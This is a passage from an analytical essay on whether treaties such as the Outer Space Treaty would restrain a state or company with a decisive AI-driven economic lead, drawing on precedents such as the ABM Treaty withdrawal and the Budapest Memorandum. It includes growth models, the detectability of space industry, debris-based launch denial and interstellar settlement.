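Bush could have started building missile defenses at once, in open breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Respect for law may explain why he did not, but he also had little to gain from a breach. The first interceptor was not in its silo until July 2004, so giving the six months' notice the treaty required hardly delayed the project. A breach would also have endangered the Russian help he wanted in Afghanistan and the negotiations on cutting nuclear weapons, which led to an agreement between the two presidents in May 2002.

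President Vladimir Putin reacted mildly at first, calling the withdrawal a mistake but saying it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia said it no longer felt bound by START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018, Putin presented a set of new weapons designed to get past American defences and described them as an answer to the withdrawal. Russia therefore responded even though the United States had left the treaty lawfully, but the most visible part of the response took more than sixteen years.

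A state with a decisive AI advantage would have even less trouble waiting out the year's notice that the Outer Space Treaty requires.

### Changing what appropriation means

In space, the United States has so far relied on reinterpreting the rules. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives American citizens and companies the right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" resources they obtain from asteroids and elsewhere in space, but requires them to respect the country's international obligations. The government argues that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty covers minerals only while they are in place, and that a company can therefore own the ice it has dug up without owning any part of the Moon.

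Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had already given this reading to a Senate committee in 1979, and the treaty's negotiating history leaves room for it. In October 1966, a French delegate asked whether "use" included extracting minerals. The Soviet delegate replied that no human activity on the Moon could justify national appropriation, but that it would be unwise to make rules for situations nobody could yet judge. However, a Belgian delegate had noted in August that several delegations took the ban to cover private property as well as sovereignty, and apparently no one contradicted this.

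A country cannot settle alone whether the Outer Space Treaty lets companies extract resources, since later practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree. The United States therefore set out to create practice that supported its view that they can. In September 2020, NASA asked companies to collect between 50 and 500 grams of lunar soil and sell it to the agency on the Moon. It signed contracts with four companies that December. NASA did not need to bring the soil back to Earth, because it wanted the sale itself. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's head, said openly that he was trying to establish a norm that companies could extract resources in compliance with the treaty.

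Bridenstine compared mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns a fish until somebody catches it. The comparison works for ownership, but it does not show that each country can regulate its own miners. Governments learned that unregulated fishing destroys stocks, and international agreements now limit much of the fishing.

The Artemis Accords, which eight countries signed in October 2020, gave the American reading wider support. They affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". NASA's first outline was firmer and did not include the word "inherently". The word was probably a concession to partners, and it leaves open whether some mining is appropriation. The Accords are also not binding, so they carry less weight as legal practice.

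Other governments objected. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, compared the plan to the invasion of Iraq and called privatising the Moon illegal. Indonesia told the UN space committee in 2021 that non-appropriation and the common heritage of mankind applied to space resources. The Stimson Center makes the critics' legal argument most directly. It argues that extracting a resource implies owning it or having the right to license it, and that the treaty rules out appropriation by use. It adds that there is no clear legal basis for deciding between two countries whose mining sites overlap.

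The American view has spread despite the objections. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws, and the Accords have grown from eight signatories to 76, including developing countries such as Brazil and Mexico. The United States may have persuaded these countries, or they may want a place in its Moon programme whatever they think of Article II. Some lawyers argue that the practice of a few spacefaring countries should carry little weight under a treaty meant to protect every country's equal access.

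The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* argues that governments left the text vague on purpose so they could adapt it to their later interests. The 1966 exchange suggests less calculation, since the negotiators put off a question about machines that did not yet exist. Either way, the first state to get there can fill the gap with its own conduct, and an actor that did nearly all the mining would also create nearly all the practice under the treaty.

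### Calls to leave the Outer Space Treaty

Some Americans think reinterpreting the Outer Space Treaty does not go far enough. The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic*, an opinion piece that followed a White House order on space policy in December 2025, urges the United States to withdraw because China and Russia already act as if the treaty did not exist, so it restrains only the United States. Outside the treaty, the government could claim territory on the Moon, lease it to miners as it leases federal land, and defend it with weapons that Article IV now forbids.

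According to the article, rivals might leave too, but they would keep the peace because a war would endanger their own investments. That might be true among equals who each had a lot to lose, but it would not reassure a country whose mines a dominant power could seize without risk.

The article treats the missile treaty as proof that a president can withdraw from a treaty without trouble from Congress or the courts. This is mostly right. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush in 2002, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The article also cites a 1979 Supreme Court ruling as holding that ending a treaty is a political dispute outside the courts' reach. Only four of the nine justices took that view, so the question is less settled than the article suggests.

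Under the United States' own reading of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, its companies can already own what they extract. Withdrawing from the treaty would also free it to claim territory, put weapons of mass destruction in orbit and build military bases on the Moon, but every other country could claim the same rights. The United States has little reason to withdraw while it needs partners for its lunar programme and has rivals that could withdraw too. A decisive AI advantage would remove both reasons for staying.

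### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. It had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

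Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both broke its promises, but its leaders did not admit this. Putin suggested in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Russian officials also said that their only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text is much broader. Unlike the American reading of Article II, this reinterpretation came after the act and persuaded few other governments.

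Ukraine gave up its main bargaining asset, the nuclear warheads, in exchange for promises about the future. Stalin had refused to make such a trade in 1946, when the Baruch Plan asked him to reveal his resources first. Many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, but that might not have worked. It would have needed time and money to gain control of them, and Russia and the West would both have tried to stop it.

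The memorandum was also weakly drafted. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" because a guarantee might have implied a duty to fight for Ukraine. The parties promised to consult if questions arose. They would seek help from the Security Council only if somebody attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and Russia had a veto there. Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, and Russia declined to take part.

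Russia was far stronger than Ukraine throughout the 1990s and 2000s, yet it seized no Ukrainian territory for almost twenty years after the signing. It acted after protesters had driven out a president friendly to Moscow and Ukraine was turning towards the European Union. By then, Russia's leaders saw more to gain from a breach, so Ukraine's weakness alone does not explain the timing. Likewise, even if a dominant actor left the asteroids alone for decades, nobody could safely infer that it would do so for another year.

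Russia attacked Ukraine despite a serious risk of punishment. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, and after the 2022 invasion they froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and armed Ukraine. Russia's leaders may have underestimated this response, or they may have thought Ukraine was worth the punishment. The United States, by contrast, refrained from attacking the Soviet Union even when it was the only nuclear power. A state that can avoid punishment has less reason to obey a rule, but it also has to want what the rule forbids before it will break it.

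### What a dominant actor would have to do

Other countries could still have penalized any of these states. The Soviet army could have occupied Europe in the 1940s, Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads in 2002, and NASA needs partners to return to the Moon. The United States may have preferred lawful exits and favourable readings because it respected law, or because it still needed so much from others. Both motives led to the same behaviour in these cases, and they would lead to different behaviour only if the need disappeared.

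A dominant state might want legal cover even then, because its officials, or AI agents trained to obey treaties, might refuse to take part in an obvious breach. How much cover it needed would depend on its aim.

| Aim | What the state would need |
|---|---|
| Mine an asteroid and keep the metal | Nothing further, on the American reading of Article II |
| Cover every useful site on a small moon | A broader reinterpretation, in which permanent occupation still counts as use |
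| Declare the moon its territory | Withdrawal, since Article II forbids such claims outright |
| Send settlement probes to other stars | Nothing at launch today; withdrawal or breach if states had agreed to ban launches |

The first two aims would bring most of the material benefit, and a state could pursue both while claiming to respect the treaty. It would need to leave or openly break the treaty only if it wanted formal title or if other states had agreed on a much clearer rule, such as a ban on launches without international approval.

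A firm is not a party to the Outer Space Treaty and so cannot withdraw from it, but it could press its government for a permissive reading or move to a country that offered one, as shipowners register their vessels in states with lax rules. More than 70 UN members have not joined the treaty, and one of them might welcome a very rich company. Moving would not help the firm as long as its old government could still punish it. A firm with a decisive advantage would not need to move, except perhaps to reassure employees who wanted to believe their work was legal.

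## Whether a breach could be seen and answered in time

Russia's most visible response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came in 2018, almost sixteen years after the treaty ended. The delay did Russia little harm, because the American economy grew by only a few per cent a year during that time. If a country's factories doubled every month, its rivals could soon lose the power to punish it. Before that happened, they would have to notice a breach of the restraint rules, agree on a response and reach whatever the offender had built.

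### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries build the same kind of self-expanding industry, but one starts later. If the delay is L and the industry doubles in size every T, the late starter is behind by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | Four months behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.008 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 4 |
| 1 month | 16 | 4,096 |

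National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, so a four-month head start hardly matters today. If economies doubled every month, that head start would leave the late starter facing an opponent sixteen times its size.

While both keep doubling at that speed, the leader stays larger by the same factor, and the late starter reaches each size four months after the leader. The late starter could therefore catch up if both eventually stopped growing. The leader's advantage becomes permanent if it uses those months to stop its rival from growing, or if both draw on a limited stock of material. If each took asteroids in proportion to its size, a leader sixteen times as large would get 94% of them.

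### When growth itself speeds up

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Once machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more machine workers, which produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so that

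Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The table assumes that the leader starts with 60% of the world economy and grows by 5% in the first year, and that it does not trade with the others.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
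| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 20, so it must break down before then. But it shows why the same delay can matter more as time passes. If a rival followed the leader's path four months behind, the leader's output would be 3% larger than the rival's after ten years, a third larger after 19, and 2.7 times as large after 19.8.

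A country needs more than half of world output to do this, because otherwise the other countries can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

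Leaving world trade would reduce the leader's output, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if the break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon make up the loss. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get terms that kept it ahead.

Davidson takes copying more seriously as an objection. A country at the frontier has to invent things, while others can buy its products, take them apart and learn how they work. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Most of the world's factories are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that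 made the United States richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if a bloc of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because there would be no human employees to leak or spy. The reader thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, might then outgrow everyone else, but with the large condition that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Other governments would still have to decide to take either step, and rapid growth alone would give them no obvious legal reason to do so.

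A company would have a harder time. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, and Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of it. If that capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimates that it would double every year just after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, and its monopoly would probably be over by then. He later decided that fast doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve its own software a great deal before construction started.

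The ban on appropriation could matter a lot. A country that led only in technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and others would catch up. But if it had taken the solar system's resources by then, its lead would become permanent. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, especially if others saw what was coming. Even dividing them in proportion to output would preserve the imbalance at the time, so it matters whether the ban holds during the few years when one country is unusually far ahead.

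### How long a lead in AI lasts

Recent experience supports the view that rivals can copy a leader's technology. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) concludes that countries now rarely keep a technological advantage for long, and that leads are narrowing even at the frontier. Rivals can still do a lot with less sophisticated versions of a technology. This judgement is about technology in general, and AI could be an exception. RAND describes a disagreement between people who expect rivals to catch up with the first country to build human-level AI, and are unsure only how quickly, and people who think the leader could entrench itself permanently.

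The critic of Plan A put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. How large an advantage that gives depends on how fast AI is improving. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that more computing power, better algorithms and improvements made after training were together equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 30 every year. At that rate, an eight-month lead is equivalent to having about ten times as much training computation. If AI took over AI research and the yearly factor rose to 1,000, the same lead would be equivalent to having 100 times as much.

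But these are leads in software. If factories and robots doubled once a year, a country would have only 1.6 times as many as a rival eight months behind, too few to safely ignore a coalition of rivals. If they doubled every month, it would have 256 times as many. The size of today's leads therefore matters less than whether better AI would quickly shorten the doubling time of physical industry.

Opinions differ widely on how soon superhuman AI could develop advanced space technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AI systems to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI regards this as a bold claim and recommends thinking harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, a structure or swarm of collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.

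### How fast industry could grow in space

The best-known calculation comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). In *Eternity in six hours*, they worked out how quickly humans could settle other galaxies if they tried, to sharpen the puzzle of why no aliens have reached Earth. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The machines use a tenth of the available energy to throw rock into space and most of the rest to process it. They take five years to turn a load of rock into working collectors, and each new collector powers more mining.

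Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass disappears in the last four years. The finished swarm could then launch probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output. That figure assumes the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the launches could take up to 11,400 years.

One writer on space governance used their model to estimate that a second country that began four years late would need about 80 times the first country's initial investment, and one that began five years late would need about 150 times. If the first country had spent $500 million, a rival four years behind would have to spend $40 billion, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment. By the formula for a head start, these figures imply a doubling time of roughly eight months, so a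 government that noticed quickly and began only four months late could still catch up for about 1.4 times the first country's investment.

The same writer expected a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. When a reader asked where this range came from, he said it was based on his own unpublished version of the model and that people should treat it as a subjective opinion.

The reader thought no country would sit still while another started such a race. Machines that could copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth, and any country that had them would begin at once, because a year's delay would be ruinous. The reader thought growth could also be much faster. At one doubling a month, an industry weighing a million tonnes would match the mass of Mercury in about four years. Another commenter doubted the whole scenario because hardly any of the necessary industry exists, and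 compared the gap to that between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Closing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret.

Heat might also slow the builders down. According to the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, Mercury's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin if the machines sent all of the Sun's power there, while no known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. On the post's assumptions, machinery that worked at 4,000 kelvin would need at least 53 years to lift the planet's mass, and machinery at 2,000 kelvin would need about 850 years. Asteroids would avoid much of this problem because they are small and far apart. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that could still be enough if the collectors were thin.

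An actor would not need to finish the swarm to become dominant. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so capturing a thousandth of it at one-third efficiency would yield about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, about six billion times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts humanity uses now. But the project would start very small. A square kilometre of panels near Mercury would supply about three gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. From there, matching humanity's present consumption would take more than eight years if output doubled every eight months, or about thirteen months if it doubled monthly.

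### Whether anyone would notice

Starting anything in space is hard without a rocket, and few organisations have one. The investment firm a16z counts only 14 that successfully launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025, four of them American and six Chinese. Governments can watch the launch sites of so few organisations. They would know less about the cargo without inspections, and they would have little chance of seeing a launch from a factory on an asteroid.

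Telescopes might not reveal a breach at first, because the collectors could be only millimetres thick and nearly invisible edge-on, and asteroids on the far side of the Sun are out of view from Earth. The writer who estimated what catching up would take put the chance that somebody could start in secret at only about 20%, and did not expect the secret to last long. But if the project doubled every eight months, it would grow to eight times its original size if it stayed hidden for two years.

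A project would become harder to hide as it grew, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. An asteroid one kilometre across in the main belt gives off roughly 200 million watts, and infrared telescopes have found many of that size. A factory that used as much power as humanity does today would give off about 100,000 times as much heat. It might direct some of the heat away from the Earth, but a telescope elsewhere in the solar system could detect that heat. A project is therefore easiest to conceal while it is small enough for others to stop or match.

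Governments could see the machines and still not know what they were for. A company could truthfully say for years that its collectors only powered a mine, and mining is legal on the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty. To respond in time, governments would have to object to how fast the operation was growing before anyone had clearly broken a rule.

They might also take too long to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led the Americans to a much riskier choice. Official schedules don't speed up by themselves either. In 2020, the American drug regulator met to discuss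 the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results. An industry that doubles every month would nearly double in that time.

Governments could agree on a response in advance, such as an automatic embargo if anyone builds an unlicensed space factory above a certain power, but an automatic response leaves less time to discover that the alarm was false. AI advisers could also help governments think faster, though the side with the best AI would probably have the best advisers too.

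If other countries responded in time, they might not need to spend as much as the offender. A commenter on *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be* argued that somebody on Earth could wreck an early structure in space with a projectile that cost far less than the structure. This would stop working once the builder controlled much more energy than the Earth. In the eight-month example, other countries could therefore punish the offender fairly cheaply during the first several years, though an attack would be a grave step against what might be an ordinary mine.

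### Closing the way to orbit

The leader could try to end that period early by keeping everyone else on the ground. One crude method would be to leave Earth first and then fill the orbits around it with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be hard, because a rocket passes through the dangerous zone in about eight minutes. At present, debris would destroy about one launch in two million, and even after a severe runaway chain of accidental collisions, 78% of launches would still get through.

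Somebody who released debris deliberately could do much more damage. Forethought estimates that each kilogram, broken into pieces about a millimetre across, would add 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to a rocket's expected number of collisions. With 10,000 tonnes of debris, a rocket would be hit 1.7 times on average, and about 18% of rockets would survive. With 40,000 tonnes, only one in 900 would. These figures assume that every hit destroys the rocket. Better shielding would save many rockets but reduce the cargo they could carry. To release 40,000 tonnes, the attacker would have to launch nearly three times the mass of everything now in orbit before anyone stopped it, and then keep replacing debris that fell back to Earth.

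Satellites are far more vulnerable to debris than rockets because they stay in orbit for years. *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a shorter version of the study, estimates that blocking launches takes about 500 times as much debris as making a satellite in low orbit unviable for a year. By that ratio, if blocking launches takes 40,000 tonnes, 80 tonnes could be enough to make satellites unviable, and a single very large rocket could carry nearly that much. An actor that wanted to hide a breach could therefore destroy many of the satellites that countries use to watch one another long before it could block launches, although the destruction would obviously alert them.

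Lasers or interceptors in orbit might be a better way to stop launches. A reader of the shorter study pointed out that weapons in space fire downwards while those on the ground have to climb out of Earth's gravity, and that night and clouds don't interrupt solar power in orbit. A rocket that is still accelerating is also large and fragile. People on the ground would have the advantage of being able to launch everything at once from one place, while the satellites would be spread around the planet. If such a blockade worked, it would turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Governments that wanted to remain able to punish a breach would therefore have good reason to treat the first pieces of a blockade as an emergency, even if nobody had yet touched an asteroid.

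### When the breach is at another star

Whether a probe that has left the solar system can still be countered depends on its speed. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a five-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light carries 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules. If the launcher wasted half its energy, one launch would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three days, so nobody could hide it with today's industry. A one-kilogram probe at a tenth of the speed of light would need only the energy a large nuclear reactor produces in ten days. But it would take 100 years to reach a star ten light years away, and a rival that knew its destination would have almost 90 years to launch a faster probe and arrive first.

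An actor that wanted the galaxy would therefore probably do better to capture the Sun's energy before launching probes. Its probes would be faster, and it could block the lasers pushing a rival's probes. *Space races settling the universe fast*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly finds that when two groups race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources gets everything. So a group that cannot stop a stronger rival gains little from watching it prepare.

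Whether anybody could undo a settlement depends on whether attack or defence is easier. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* presents this as deciding whether a settled universe would be peaceful, since conquest would not be worthwhile if defenders had the advantage. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) notes that an invader has to slow down when it arrives and must carry the fuel for this all the way. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a fusion rocket needs a starting mass of about 20 kilograms to stop a 30-gram payload travelling at half the speed of light, and 13.6 tonnes at 80% of the speed of light.

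A missile does not have to stop at its target, but it can only destroy, and the attacker would still have to take and hold the star. One rough estimate is that a defender with its own Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker using a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps a twentieth. A fight would be closer to even in the first years after arrival, before the settlers had built much. By the same estimate, they would need about twenty years to build a simple swarm.

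If the settled star is ten light years away, those twenty years will be over before a response can arrive, because the news takes ten years to reach Earth and a fleet travelling just below the speed of light takes slightly more than ten years to get there. At Alpha Centauri, a little over four light years away, a fleet that left as soon as the news came could arrive about nine years into that period, while the settlers were still weak. So unless a fleet is already on its way, other governments could hope to reverse a breach only at the very nearest stars. A strong defence would make war between settled stars unlikely, but it would also protect whoever had broken the rule to get there first.
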